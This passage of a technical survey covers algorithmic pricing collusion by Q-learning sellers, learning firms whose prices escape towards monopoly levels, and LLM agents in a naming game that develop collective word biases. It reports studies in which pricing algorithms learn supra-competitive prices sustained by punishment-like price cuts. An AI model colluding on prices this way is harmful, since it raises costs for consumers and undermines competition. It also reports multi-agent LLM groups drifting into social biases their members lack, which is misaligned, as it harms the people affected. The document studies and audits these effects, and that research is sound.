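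The predicted boundary's location seems right, since moving it in either direction along R, P or γ lowered the score. But the true boundary is curved, while the predicted one is a straight line in R and P, and the two diverge as the discount factor rises. The score also falls when the agents learn and explore more slowly, from 0.92 at α = ε = 0.1 to 0.85 at 0.05 and 0.82 at 0.025. At these lower rates, 200 million rounds may be too few to erase the effect of the agents' starting points. In that case, the basins of attraction matter again, and so does the size of the learning steps.

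## Q-learning price setters in a duopoly

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated Q-learning sellers that remember the last round of a market with 15 possible prices. Each seller has about 10²⁶⁴ strategies, compared with 16 for a Q-learner that remembers the last round of the prisoner's dilemma. The sellers usually ended up charging more than the one-shot Nash equilibrium price (supra-competitive prices), and the study started a long debate about whether pricing software could collude without instructions to do so. Theorists have since proved results about related learners, mostly about behavior near an equilibrium, while critics have questioned whether the simulated sellers collude at all.

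### The 2020 simulations

Two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In every round they set prices p₁ and p₂ at the same time, and seller 1 sells

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/μ) / [ exp((2 − p₁)/μ) + exp((2 − p₂)/μ) + 1 ]

with μ = 0.25. This is the softmax rule applied to customers, who choose between the two products and buying nothing. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, both sellers charge 1.47 and earn 0.22 per round. To maximise their joint profit, both would have to charge 1.92, and each would earn 0.34. The 15 prices run in equal steps from 1.43 to 1.97.

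The sellers are ordinary Q-learners with a discount factor γ of 0.95. Each sees both prices from the last round, which makes 225 states and 3,375 estimates. They use epsilon-greedy exploration, with ε falling as exp(−βt). In the main experiment, the learning rate α is 0.15 and β is 4 × 10⁻⁶, so ε starts at 1 and falls to 0.37 after 250,000 rounds and 0.02 after about a million. Each estimate starts at the value the price would have if the rival always chose at random.

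Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. They counted a run as converged once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any state for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all runs converged, taking from 400,000 to several million rounds, with an average of 850,000 in the middle of the parameter grid. They measured success by the profit gain, which is 0% at the one-shot Nash profit and 100% at the joint maximum. It averaged between 70% and 90% across the grid and 85% in the main experiment. With three sellers it fell to 64%, and with four to 56%.

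To find out why the sellers did not undercut each other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to cut its price for a single round after convergence. The rival typically responded with a cut of its own. From a shared price of 1.78, for example, it went down to about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The cut reduced the deviating seller's discounted profit by 3–4% on average, and it failed to pay in more than 95% of cases. After a small forced cut, both sellers went even lower in the next round. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign of punishment, because a system that merely drifts back to its rest point would have no reason to overshoot. (Stable systems with several variables can overshoot too, so this particular sign is weak.)

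Later researchers have confirmed the high prices but disputed the explanation. Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, repeated the main experiment 500 times with a slightly different price grid, and no run ended at competitive profits. The average profit gain was only 65%, perhaps because they stopped each run after a million rounds, when ε was still about 2%.

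### What the differential equations predict

Calvano and colleagues considered using an ODE. They decided against it because they expected to have to solve the equations numerically, in which case they could just as well simulate the sellers. Possnig (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, gets a tractable equation by changing the learner. Two firms choose quantities on a continuous scale, and each has a policy x(s), the quantity it produces in state s. A firm estimates what other quantities would earn and moves its policy a small step towards the best one. If the steps shrink over time and the estimates become accurate fast enough, the policies follow

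dx(s)/dt = B(s) − x(s)

where B(s) is the best response in state s to the rival's whole policy. The rest points are equilibria of the repeated game. Under some regularity conditions, Possnig proves that the firms converge to a stable rest point with positive probability and to an unstable one with probability zero.

Producing the one-shot Nash quantity in every state is always a rest point, but its stability depends on what the states record. Suppose there are two states, A and B, and a partly random market price that tends to fall as output rises. Under a last-price rule, the state is A after a low price and B after a high one. Under what Possnig calls a direction-switching rule, a low price switches the state and a high price leaves it unchanged.

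If the rival produces slightly less in A than in B, A becomes the more profitable state. Under the switching rule, a firm in A wants to avoid a low price and cuts its output, while a firm in B wants a low price and raises its output. Each firm's response therefore reinforces the difference between the states. Under the last-price rule, a low price leads to A from either state, so the firm raises its output equally in both, and the difference does not grow.

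Possnig's criterion makes this precise. The Nash equilibrium is unstable, and so unlearnable, if

| b + kγ (P′(A→B) + P′(B→A)) / [ 1 − γ + γ(P(A→B) + P(B→A)) ] | > 1

Here the P are the probabilities of switching state, and the P′ are their rates of change as one firm raises its output. b is the slope of the one-shot best response, and k is the marginal effect of the rival's output on a firm's profit, divided by the curvature of that profit in the firm's own output. Under the last-price rule with a single cutoff between low and high prices, the two P′ cancel, so the Nash equilibrium is learnable whenever it would be without memory. Under the switching rule, they add. With linear demand and constant unit costs, b is −1/2 and k is half the Nash quantity. For very patient firms, the Nash equilibrium is then unlearnable if 1% more output by one firm raises the probability of a low price by more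 than 3%.

Under further conditions, the firms can instead learn to produce little in one state and a lot in the other, with the high output serving as punishment. In a simulation for the 2023 version of the paper, Possnig started firms close to the Nash equilibrium, and they moved close to a collusive equilibrium of this kind.

Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, stay closer to the 2020 algorithm. They start from the folk theorem, a result that patient enough players can sustain almost any feasible payoffs in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the others could hold them down to. If players are patient enough and have a long enough memory, there is a strict equilibrium with payoffs close to any of these. They prove that Q-learners keep playing this equilibrium forever, with probability as close to 1 as desired,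 if their estimates start close enough to it and their learning rates are small enough.

This result shows that collusion can last, but it also applies to competition. If a seller strictly loses by leaving the one-shot Nash price, then always charging that price is also a strict equilibrium. Yet none of Eschenbaum and Meylahn's 500 runs ended there, so the usual starting estimates must lead elsewhere. The outcome depends on the basins of attraction, whose sizes Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave to future work. Basin formulas exist for much smaller games, such as the simplified prisoner's dilemma of the last section. The theorem also concerns strategies that are best responses after every history, which the sellers in the 2020 simulations very rarely learned.

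Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, a revised version of a 2025 paper, work with the Q-learning estimates directly instead of an ODE. Their sellers explore until a deadline and then always choose the price with the highest estimate. A high price p becomes permanent if two conditions hold for each seller at the deadline:

- The estimate for p is the highest one, both in the current state and in the state where everyone has just charged p.
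- In the latter state, no other price has an estimate above the value of earning the profit from p forever.

The second condition matters because the estimate for p then moves towards this value, while the estimates for the other prices no longer change.

Sellers can meet both conditions without learning to punish. If all estimates start at zero and everyone happens to charge p throughout the exploration phase, nobody finds out what undercutting would earn. From this one path, Chica and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability of lock-in. For two sellers and 15 prices, the bound is at most 15⁻⁴, or about 1 in 50,000. The true probability may be far higher, since many other paths lead to p. The argument works for the competitive price too, so we can't use it to tell which price is more likely.

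The lock-in conditions carry over to the 2020 simulations because exponentially fading exploration stops after finitely many rounds. But the sellers' ignorance of undercutting is a poor explanation for those results. If two sellers have settled on a pair of prices by the time ε falls to 2%, each will still try any particular price cut a few hundred times before exploration ends.

The three results differ from the simulations in these ways:

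| Result | What it assumes | What the 2020 sellers did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possnig | Continuous quantities, shrinking steps, value estimates that become accurate | Chose from 15 prices, with a constant learning rate and many outdated estimates |
| Askenazi-Golan and colleagues | A start near a strict equilibrium, steps that shrink with each visit, enough memory | Started from values against a random rival, with a constant learning rate and one round of memory |
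| Chica and colleagues (probability bounds) | Softmax exploration up to a deadline, estimates that start at zero or at random | Explored with a slowly falling ε, about 250,000 times each |

### Is it collusion?

In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel analyse how Q-learning works and see no immediate reason for alarm. In the *Management Science* version (2026), they argue that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. They also object that the competitors have to commit to the same algorithm.

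With a discount factor of 0.95, the first 100 rounds carry 99.4% of the weight in a seller's objective, but convergence takes hundreds of thousands of rounds. At one price change a day, 850,000 rounds take more than 2,300 years. At one a minute, they take 1.6 years, but hardly any firm discounts its profits by 5% a minute. A realistic discount factor for such short rounds would be very close to 1, and Calvano and colleagues found that profit gains eventually fall as the discount factor approaches 1, because Q-learning itself works badly there.

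They acknowledged in 2020 that the timescale was an open issue, but replied that prices start to rise long before the sellers converge. Other algorithms may be faster. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (Sivachandran and Paleja, 2026) cites Hettich's finding that Q-learners with neural networks reach such prices sooner. Language models can set prices without any training in the market.

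Firms could also train their software in a simulated market before using it, but Eschenbaum and Meylahn's results suggest that collusion learned this way may not carry over to real competitors. When they paired sellers from separate runs, the average profit gain fell from 65% to 14%, because each seller's strategy fitted only the partner it had trained with. The strategies stayed fixed in this test, so we don't know how quickly the new pairs would have learned to collude again.

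The critics do not deny that algorithms can collude. Possnig reports that *Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly* (Meylahn and den Boer, 2022) used ODE methods to prove that a specific algorithm can learn to do so.

Xavier Lambin accepts that high prices and apparent punishments occur, but denies that one causes the other. In *Less than meets the eye* (2024), he attributes both to simultaneous experiments and slow learning. If two sellers happen to try high prices in the same round, both earn well, and a slow learner may keep its price high long afterward. In 2023, Ibrahim Abada and Lambin had already attributed the high prices to imperfect exploration, arguing that exploration fades before the sellers have properly learned that undercutting is profitable.

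The 2020 results only partly support this view. Profit gains tended to be largest when exploration faded slowly, although extremely slow fading reduced them again. If early fading were the whole explanation, more exploration should have lowered profits throughout. Sellers without memory also earned little more than the coarse price grid alone would produce, so memory mattered in this market. Lambin reports that high prices can emerge quickly without memory, and the results for memoryless learners in the prisoner's dilemma show how much this depends on payoffs and exploration. Profit gains also fell at lower discount factors, as they should if sellers collude, but this is weaker evidence because the discount factor also changes the effective speed of learning.

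Fading exploration leaves many estimates out of date. A given estimate is visited purely by chance only when both sellers explore in one round and the seller explores again in the next, so the frequency of such visits falls in proportion to ε³. In the main experiment, each estimate gets about 20 of these visits, and about 95% of them occur in the first 250,000 rounds, while the rival still chooses at random at least 37% of the time. A seller's response to an unusual pair of prices may therefore date from this early period, even if its rival has since learned correctly that the response makes undercutting unprofitable.

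This would explain why the sellers optimised well at their long-run prices but less well elsewhere. In the main experiment, both sellers played best responses along the path of play in about half the runs. The average loss from not playing a best response was 0.2% on that path and 1.8% across all states. Lambin, Abada and Tchakarov report in *Collusion by mistake* that more sophisticated algorithms can exploit seemingly collusive ones, but the 0.2% loss suggests that the sellers of 2020 left little to exploit once they had converged.

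Calvano and colleagues later called collusion genuine if rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious if the algorithms fail to discover that undercutting is profitable. In the working-paper version of *Algorithmic Collusion*, they reaffirm that sellers who explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. They were answering John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, whose sellers explored mechanically, so they do not address Lambin's causal claim there.

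Testing that claim would require removing the punishments and seeing whether prices fall. Sivachandran and Paleja come close to this by reducing a seller's reward whenever its choice of price depends on whether the rival has just deviated. This penalty substantially reduces collusion in both price and quantity competition. However, their method also steers the learners towards the competitive equilibrium, which may account for part of the effect.

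### Auditing strategies as graphs

Once learning has stopped, we can draw the two sellers' strategies as a graph. Each of the 225 pairs of prices is a node, with an arrow to the pair the sellers would charge next. Every path ends in an attractor, which is either a single pair that repeats or a cycle of pairs. The nodes that lead to the same attractor form its basin, and the basin share is the fraction of all nodes in the largest basin. These basins are sets of price pairs, whereas the basins of the learning dynamics are sets of Q-value estimates.

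Eschenbaum and Meylahn asked whether an auditor could recognise collusion from the shape of this graph, without knowing prices, costs or demand. They first examined all 101 Nash equilibria of a version of the game with three prices. In the collusive equilibria, most paths back to the high price pass through a punishment state. They measured this bottleneck by maximum betweenness, the largest number of nodes whose paths to the attractor all pass through the same node outside the attractor. They then trained 1,800 pairs of Q-learners at six discount factors from 0.1 to 0.95, and correlated both measures with the profit gain. They also tested Decentralized Q-learning, which learns in batches of rounds.

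| Strategies | Basin share | Maximum betweenness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 101 equilibria with three prices | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Q-learners, all 1,800 runs | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Q-learners, discount factor 0.95 only | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Decentralized Q-learning, five prices | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Q-learners at 0.95, original and re-paired | 0.38 | 0.69 |

Basin share is informative only if competitive strategies split the graph into several basins. Q-learners with a low discount factor price competitively, but their graphs have only 1.1 attractors on average. Nearly all states lead to the same outcome, as they do under collusion, so a large basin share does little to distinguish competition from collusion. Re-paired sellers have 2.4 attractors on average, compared with 1.3 for the original pairs, so a small basin share suggests that the sellers' strategies do not fit together. Even at a discount factor of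 0.95, basin share has a correlation of 0.41 with profit gains and so accounts for only about 17% of their variation.

The bottleneck is a better indicator. In the median graph among runs at 0.95 with profit gains above 80%, 223 of the 224 states outside the attractor passed through the same node on their way back to it. This fits the punishments Calvano and colleagues observed, but it cannot show that the punishments caused the high prices.

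The method misses grim triggers because their high-price state is cut off from the much larger basin where both sellers charge the low price. In the game with three prices, 27 of the 28 equilibria that look competitive are grim triggers, although Q-learners rarely learn them. Eschenbaum and Meylahn recommend using the graph as a screening tool alongside evidence on prices, since a bottleneck can have innocent causes. The number of states also grows quickly with memory. With three rounds of memory instead of one, an auditor would have to query more than 11 million states.

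### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence is a study of German petrol stations by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, first circulated in 2020 and published in 2024. Possnig cites the early version as finding that profit margins rose 28% after a critical mass of firms had adopted pricing algorithms. Chica and colleagues report that adoption raised margins only in markets with more than one station. Sivachandran and Paleja add that margins in duopolies rose where both stations had adopted the algorithms.

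The pattern points to weaker competition, because better demand estimates alone should also have helped stations without local competitors. Several mechanisms could have weakened competition. The algorithms may have learned to punish price cuts. Chica and colleagues suggest that the algorithms may instead have locked in high prices without learning any punishment. They also cite theoretical work in which simple pricing rules raise prices without reinforcement learning, and Joseph Harrington's result that a software vendor serving competing firms would choose a design that raises the industry's profits.

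We cannot distinguish between these explanations from price data alone. A price history does not show how a station would have responded to prices that never occurred. As long as two stations keep their prices high, strategies with and without punishment produce the same data. When prices fall, the cause may be punishment or a change in costs or demand.

Forcing one seller to cut its price could reveal that the other punishes price cuts, but not how the software learned to do so. Complete access to the current strategies would not show this either, because different learning processes can arrive at the same strategy. To identify the process, an investigator would need the update rule, the exploration schedule and a record of how the estimates changed during training.

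## Firms that estimate how their rival reacts

Unlike the Q-learning sellers, which had no model of their market, a firm can fit a model of its rival to past prices and use it to set its own price. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, study two such firms. Each maximises only its current profit and remembers only a few estimates, so neither can plan a punishment or be deterred by one. The ODE that approximates their learning has a single stable rest point, at the competitive price. In simulations, however, both firms repeatedly move away from that price and raise their prices almost to the monopoly level.

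### Two models of a rival

A firm sells

q = A − B × own price + C × rival's price

and has no costs. Take A = B = 1 and C = 0.5. If the firm expects its rival to charge p′, its profit p(1 − p + 0.5p′) is highest at p = (1 + 0.5p′)/2. In the Nash equilibrium both charge the same price, so p = (1 + 0.5p)/2, which gives p = 0.67, or A/(2B − C) in general. Each firm then earns 0.44. Two firms that maximised their joint profit would charge A/(2(B − C)) = 1 and earn 0.5 each.

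Each firm entertains two models of its rival. In the first, the rival's price is a constant. In the second, it is a linear reaction, k + s × own price. Putting the linear reaction into the demand equation and maximising profit gives the price

p = (A + Ck) / (2(B − Cs))

With s = 0, this is the ordinary best response. A firm that believes k = 0 and s = 1 thinks its rival will match its price, so it expects to sell 1 − 0.5p and charges 1, the monopoly price. If both firms believe this, both charge 1, and each sees the price it predicted.

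Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium because the forecasts are right at the prices the firms charge, though they may be wrong at every other price. These equilibria form a line. If both firms believe in the same slope s and k makes their forecasts correct, both charge A/(2B − C(1 + s)). In the example, this price is 0.67 for s = 0, 0.8 for s = 0.5 and 1 for s = 1.

Random price experiments leave the Nash price as the only rest point. Cho and Williams add an independent random shock to each firm's price in every round. While beliefs stay fixed, the rival's price does not respond to these shocks, so regressing one price on the other gives a slope of zero. Only the Nash price is consistent with that slope. Cho and Williams show that this rest point is stable, and that beliefs converge to it with probability one if the learning rate falls like 1/n, whichever models the firms use.

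### How a climb starts

In most simulations the learning rate α is constant, so the firms gradually forget old data. After each round, each firm re-estimates both models by least squares. It charges a weighted average of the two recommended prices, and the weight shifts towards the model with the higher average profit.

Suppose both firms rely on the linear model, and the shocks have a standard deviation of 0.05, or a variance of 0.0025. By chance, the two firms' shocks go up and down together for a while, and both firms estimate a slope of 0.2. Each now thinks that its rival will partly follow a price increase, so each raises its price from 0.667 to 0.704. Sustaining a slope of 0.2 requires a covariance between the prices of 0.2 × 0.0025 = 0.0005. Further shocks add nothing to the covariance on average, but the joint increase of 0.037 adds 0.037² ≈ 0.0014. The estimated slope therefore rises,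 and the firms raise their prices again.

With a slope of 0.05, the same calculation gives the opposite result. The joint increase is only 0.0085 and contributes 0.00007, less than the 0.00013 required to sustain the slope, so the slope falls back towards zero. The break-even slope would be about 0.09 if average prices stayed at the Nash level, but the averages catch up with the higher prices, which then no longer count as a deviation. In a numerical solution of the full ODE for this example, prices rise to about 0.75 with an initial slope of 0.2, and to nearly 0.9 with one of 0.25, before returning to 0.67.

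The climb ends at the monopoly price because the firms have no reason to go higher. Once their intended prices stop moving, only the independent shocks still vary the prices, so the correlation that the firms learned during the climb fades from their data and both estimated slopes decline. One firm then makes a large cut, the other holds its price for a while before undercutting, and both eventually return to near the Nash price. Small differences in beliefs determine which firm cuts first. As with the spontaneous coupling of Q-learners, independent experiments produce coordinated behaviour.

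Cho and Williams simulated 10,000 rounds with A = B = 1 and C = 0.7, which give a Nash price of 0.77 and a monopoly price of 1.67. The learning rate was 0.01, and the shock variance in the main plotted run was 0.0025. (The text gives 0.025, but climbs should be far rarer at that value.) They do not report an average frequency for price-cutting episodes. In a run where both firms used only the linear model, price cutting began around round 1,000 and again around round 3,100, which suggests an episode roughly every 2,000 rounds.

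These episodes pay. Average profits depend on the models as follows, with firm 1's profit first:

| | Firm 2: constant | Firm 2: linear reaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Firm 1: constant** | 0.5913, 0.5913 | 0.5909, 0.5911 |
| **Firm 1: linear reaction** | 0.5911, 0.5909 | 0.6796, 0.6796 |

When both firms use the linear model, they earn a profit a little over a third of the way from the Nash profit to the monopoly profit of 0.83. The table has the structure of a stag hunt, with the linear model as stag. A firm loses only 0.0002 by adopting the linear model alone, and gains 0.0887 by adopting it when its rival already uses it. In the simulation, both firms put nearly all their weight on the linear model most of the time.

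Cho and Williams also argue that this weight converges to one as the shocks become small. The simulation is better evidence for this than their proof, because the proof assumes that the weight stays below a fixed bound less than one.

The prices look much like those of a cartel that broke down and whose members then punished each other. Cho and Williams conclude that parallel price increases are not evidence of collusion unless one also has inside information about the algorithm.

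### The price of an unlikely path

The ODE describes the later part of the climb and the whole return, but not how often chance starts a climb. For that we need large deviations theory, which assigns each path a number that is higher the less likely the path is. In the stag hunt we could count mistakes instead, but here the shocks vary continuously.

We add a push v to the ODE:

rate of change of beliefs = expected change + v

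The push v represents a run of shocks that do not average out. The action of a path measures how unlikely the path is, and it is zero for a path that follows the ODE. If both firms use the constant model and the shocks are normal with variance σ², a push adds |v|²/(2σ²) to the action per unit of time. Let S be the lowest total action of any path that leaves a given region around the rest point. For small α, the probability of leaving within a fixed time is roughly exp(−S/α), and the expected time to leave is roughly exp(S/α). If the beliefs leave, they almost certainly leave near the point where the lowest-action path does.

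With the constant model we can calculate S exactly. In the worked example, S is 1.5x²/σ² for a rise of x above the Nash price in both forecasts. A rise of 0.05 gives S = 1.5, so at a learning rate of 0.01 the wait for such a rise is of the order of e¹⁵⁰. The most likely path is the ODE's return path in reverse, and a joint fall in prices is exactly as likely as a joint rise of the same size.

The linear model has to be solved numerically, but a rough calculation shows why it is so different. At a learning rate α of 0.01, a firm's estimates rest on the equivalent of about 200 equally weighted rounds. If the shocks are independent, the estimated slope then fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of √(α/2), or about 0.07. The probability of reaching a slope s by luck is therefore roughly exp(−s²/α), where s² is 0.04 for a slope of 0.2. Beyond that point, the ODE carries prices upwards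 without any more unlikely shocks.

| Learning rate α | Standard deviation of the slope | exp(0.04/α) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 55 |
| 0.005 | 0.05 | 3,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

Smaller experimental shocks make an escape harder with the constant model, because S is proportional to 1/σ², but easier with the linear model. In the linear model, the chance fluctuations in the slope depend on the number of rounds, not on the size of the shocks, and a small joint price increase stands out more when the shocks are small. Firms using the linear model should therefore climb more often when they experiment less.

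This way of analysing learning comes from macroeconomics. Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, used one ODE for convergence to equilibrium and another for escapes from it. Williams (2018), in *Escape Dynamics in Learning Models*, gives a general method for finding how often beliefs escape, in which direction and along which path. He stresses that many models have no prominent escapes. In one of his examples, a monopolist learns its demand curve, the equilibrium is unique, and beliefs converge to it as the learning rate shrinks. Large price swings still recur if cost and demand shocks are correlated, but not if they are independent.

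Here the landscape in which the ball rolls has only one valley, at the Nash price, so there is no second outcome for the noise to select. A low lip surrounds the valley floor, and a ball that gets over it rolls a long way before returning to the same floor. Stochastic stability would correctly pick out the Nash price, but that isn't helpful if the firms spend much of their time away from it.

In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) describe a model in which rare events do select a high-profit outcome. Their firms are patient, condition their output on past public signals, and test whether their beliefs about rivals fit the data. A firm whose beliefs pass the test still occasionally replaces them, but less often when its profit is high. If the firms are patient enough, remember enough and monitor accurately enough, then as this exploration and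 testing errors become rare, they spend nearly all their time at outcomes where even the worst-off firm earns more than in the one-shot Nash equilibrium. These outcomes are approximate equilibria of the repeated game, and Cho and Williams's short-sighted firms could not sustain them.

### When escapes are not rare

The exponential law holds for small learning rates, and 0.01 is probably too large for it to hold in the simulated market. With C = 0.7 and a shock variance of 0.0025, solving the ODE numerically shows that an initial slope of 0.06 dies away and one of 0.07 starts a large climb. The threshold between them is about one standard deviation of the estimated slope, so ordinary random variation can start a climb at these settings. Much of the interval between episodes may therefore be the time it takes for prices to fall and for the data from the last climb to fade.

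Janjgava and Slobodyan (2011), in *Duopoly Competition, Escape Dynamics and Non-cooperative Collusion*, study a related market in which firms choose quantities. Each firm estimates a demand curve from its own output and the market price, without observing its rival's output. The Nash equilibrium is again the only rest point and is stable, and beliefs again escape towards the cartel. But in their approximation, the expected wait for an escape is proportional to σ⁴/(α²q⁴), where α is the learning rate, σ² is the variance of the shocks to each firm's output, and q is its Nash output. Halving the learning rate makes the wait four times as long, whereas under an exponential law it would square the factor exp(S/α).

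The lengths of the waits suggest that the two laws hold at different learning rates. In Janjgava and Slobodyan's simulations, at learning rates around 0.001, beliefs crossed the threshold within a few hundred rounds on average, before the firms had replaced even a third of their old data. The threshold was so close to the rest point that ordinary fluctuations reached it, and the pull of the ODE hardly mattered. The exponential law should apply at learning rates low enough for the threshold to lie several standard deviations from the rest point. We would have to check which case a real pricing program falls into before using either formula.

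### Sellers who leave their rival out

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, ask whether a seller should include competitors' prices in its demand model. An informed seller includes them, while an oblivious seller fits a straight line to only its own prices and sales, as if it were a monopolist. All sellers estimate demand by least squares from noisy sales, choose the price that looks best, and add a random perturbation to it.

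An oblivious seller never looks at its rival's prices, but it ends up with the same mistaken belief about the rival as Cho and Williams's firm with the linear model. If the rival's price has tended to move by s when the seller's own price moved by 1, the seller loses fewer customers from a price increase than it would have against a rival with a fixed price. It therefore estimates the effect of its own price as B − Cs when the true effect is B. The least-squares formulas then give the same price as before, (A + Ck)/(2(B − Cs)), apart from errors due to noisy demand.

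What happens next depends on how the sellers experiment:

- If all sellers are oblivious and their price variation fades at a suitable rate, average prices converge, but to a limit that differs from run to run. In symmetric markets where the estimated slopes settle down, the possible limits include the line of self-confirming prices from the worked example. Three simulations with identical settings ended near the Nash price, near the monopoly price and in between.
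- If all sellers are oblivious and never stop experimenting, prices apart from the perturbations converge to the Nash equilibrium. The proof needs experiments that are strong relative to the feedback between sellers. In 18 simulated markets that violated this condition by one to two orders of magnitude, prices converged anyway.
- If some or all sellers are informed, prices also converge to the Nash equilibrium, under further conditions on exploration and on how strongly the sellers affect each other.

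When experiments faded over time, high prices were common only if both sellers experimented on the same schedule. If one seller's prices vary much more than the others', that seller learns to respond correctly, but the others generally do not. Wu and Zeevi argue that oblivious sellers would therefore compete to experiment more, until none lets its experiments fade and the high prices disappear. This last step is an argument about incentives, since the sellers in the model do not choose their own exploration schedules.

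For oblivious sellers who keep experimenting, Wu and Zeevi also derive the ODE for average prices, variances and covariances. Its only rest point is at the Nash price and is locally stable, as in Cho and Williams. The long-run results also agree, because Wu and Zeevi's sellers weight all past data equally, which amounts to a learning rate of 1/n, and Cho and Williams also prove convergence for that case. Recurrent climbs need a constant learning rate, so that a few dozen correlated rounds can still shift a firm's estimates after a million rounds. Oblivious sellers who discount old data should also have these climbs, since they use the same pricing rule, though noisy demand would make their estimates less similar. Wu and Zeevi did not simulate this.

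Prices can also spend a long time away from a locally stable rest point when the learning steps shrink. With a learning rate of 1/n, one unit of ODE time lasts from round n to about round 2.7n. If prices climb early on and take five units to return, they are back only when the round number has grown about 150-fold. A run whose prices climb in the first 1,000 rounds could therefore still have high prices after 100,000, and someone who stopped it there might mistake those prices for the limit.

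The two papers differ on which model is better for a firm. In Cho and Williams's market, the linear reaction earns more than the constant forecast when both firms use it. In Wu and Zeevi's, informed sellers always do at least as well as oblivious ones. In one simulated duopoly with a Nash profit of 3.19, two informed sellers earned 3.19 each, while two oblivious sellers earned 2.99 each with strong permanent experiments and 3.16 each with weaker ones. In a mixed pair, the informed seller earned 3.19 and the oblivious one 3.09.

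Two assumptions account for the difference. First, Wu and Zeevi's oblivious sellers must keep running costly experiments that informed sellers can phase out, whereas Cho and Williams make all firms experiment equally. Second, with a learning rate of 1/n there are no recurrent climbs to offset the losses from the mistaken model. A firm that discounts old data, which is sensible if demand changes over time, could therefore profit from ignoring its rival, provided that the rival does the same.

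## Language models agreeing on a word

Q-learners and price-setting firms revise a few estimates after each round. An LLM agent is a large language model that chooses its actions from a text prompt. Its weights are usually fixed, so only the record of past play in its prompt changes. If that record is short, we can list every possible record and measure how the model responds to each. We can then write an equation for a whole group without a theory of how language models work.

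The clearest case is the naming game, in which two agents drawn at random from a group each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Each scores 100 points if the words match and loses 50 if they differ. The prompt shows an agent its last five encounters, including the words both agents picked and the points scored. It describes a game between two players and doesn't mention a larger group. The payoffs are the same for both words, so either could become the group's convention.

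Groups of language models do settle on a shared word, and they can favour one of two words even if a single agent with no history picks each equally often. The strength and direction of this collective bias differ between models. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) summarise their earlier experiments on it in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*.

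### Turning a model into a table

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) replaced the language model with a lookup table so they could study larger groups. A language model scores every possible next token. The prompt asks for the answer before the reasoning, so the chosen word always appears at a known position. Flint and colleagues read the scores of the two allowed words at that position and converted them into probabilities using softmax with a temperature of 0.5.

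Each encounter has four possible outcomes, since the agent and its partner each said one of two words. An agent with h past encounters therefore has one of 4^h possible memories. Agents start with an empty memory and keep at most five encounters, so the total is

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

After filling in 1,365 probabilities, one can simulate any number of agents without calling the model again.

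Flint and colleagues checked the table in two ways. For Microsoft's Phi-4 and the words "his" and "her", they sampled 1,000 answers from the model for each of the 64 memories with three encounters. The frequencies differed significantly from the table in 4 cases at the 5% level, compared with about 3 expected by chance. They also compared whole groups for three combinations of model and words, and the simulated groups favoured the same word about as often as groups that called the model at every step. The results for thousands of agents come from the tables alone, which seems safe as long as every agent runs the same model and its answer depends only on the prompt.

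### The rate equation

Let x(k) be the share of agents with memory k. As the group grows, these shares follow the mean-field equation

dx(k)/dt = −x(k) + Σ x(i) x(j) P(k | i, j), with the sum over all memories i and j

where one unit of time gives each agent one encounter on average.

The term −x(k) counts the agents that had memory k before an encounter. They leave at rate 1 because each encounter rewrites the memory. The sum counts the agents that have memory k afterwards. In a random encounter, the agent has memory i and its partner has memory j with probability x(i)x(j), and P(k | i, j) is the probability that the agent then has memory k. If an encounter leaves an agent's memory unchanged, the agent is counted in both terms and its contributions cancel.

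We get P from the table. Let q(i) be the probability that an agent with memory i says word A. When agents with memories i and j meet, both say A with probability q(i)q(j). An agent adds this match to its memory and drops the oldest encounter if the memory is full. The other three outcomes have probabilities q(i)(1 − q(j)), (1 − q(i))q(j) and (1 − q(i))(1 − q(j)). As with populations of Q-learners, we use the product x(i)x(j) because we assume that two agents who meet have independent histories. But here there are finitely many possible memories, so we get 1,365 ordinary differential equations instead of a single equation for a density.

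A memory of one encounter shows how a group can end up with a bias that its members lack. Suppose agents repeat a word after a match, and after a mismatch say A with probability m. If a share p of all words is currently A, an encounter ends in a match on A with probability p² and in a mismatch with probability 2p(1 − p). The rate equation then reduces to

dp/dt = p² + 2m·p(1 − p) − p = (2m − 1)·p(1 − p)

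Individual bias, the choice an agent makes with an empty memory, sets only the starting value of p. The direction p moves from there depends on m. With m = 0.6, a large group moves to A whether its members initially choose A 60%, 50% or 40% of the time. This amplifies their bias in the first case, creates one in the second and reverses it in the third. Starting from 40%, the share of A passes 98% after about 21 encounters per agent.

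Flint and colleagues found all three patterns in groups of 24 agents. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of eleven word pairs and four models: Phi-4, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Qwen's QwQ-32B and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The pairs included "man" and "woman" and others known to be sensitive to social bias. For "her" and "his", the models had nearly the same tendencies individually, but in groups QwQ-32B and Phi-4 favoured "her" while GPT-4o and Llama favoured "his". A simpler naming game in which agents have a fixed bias was most accurate for Phi-4, but even for that model its predictions were far off for five of the eleven pairs.

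### Two consensus states

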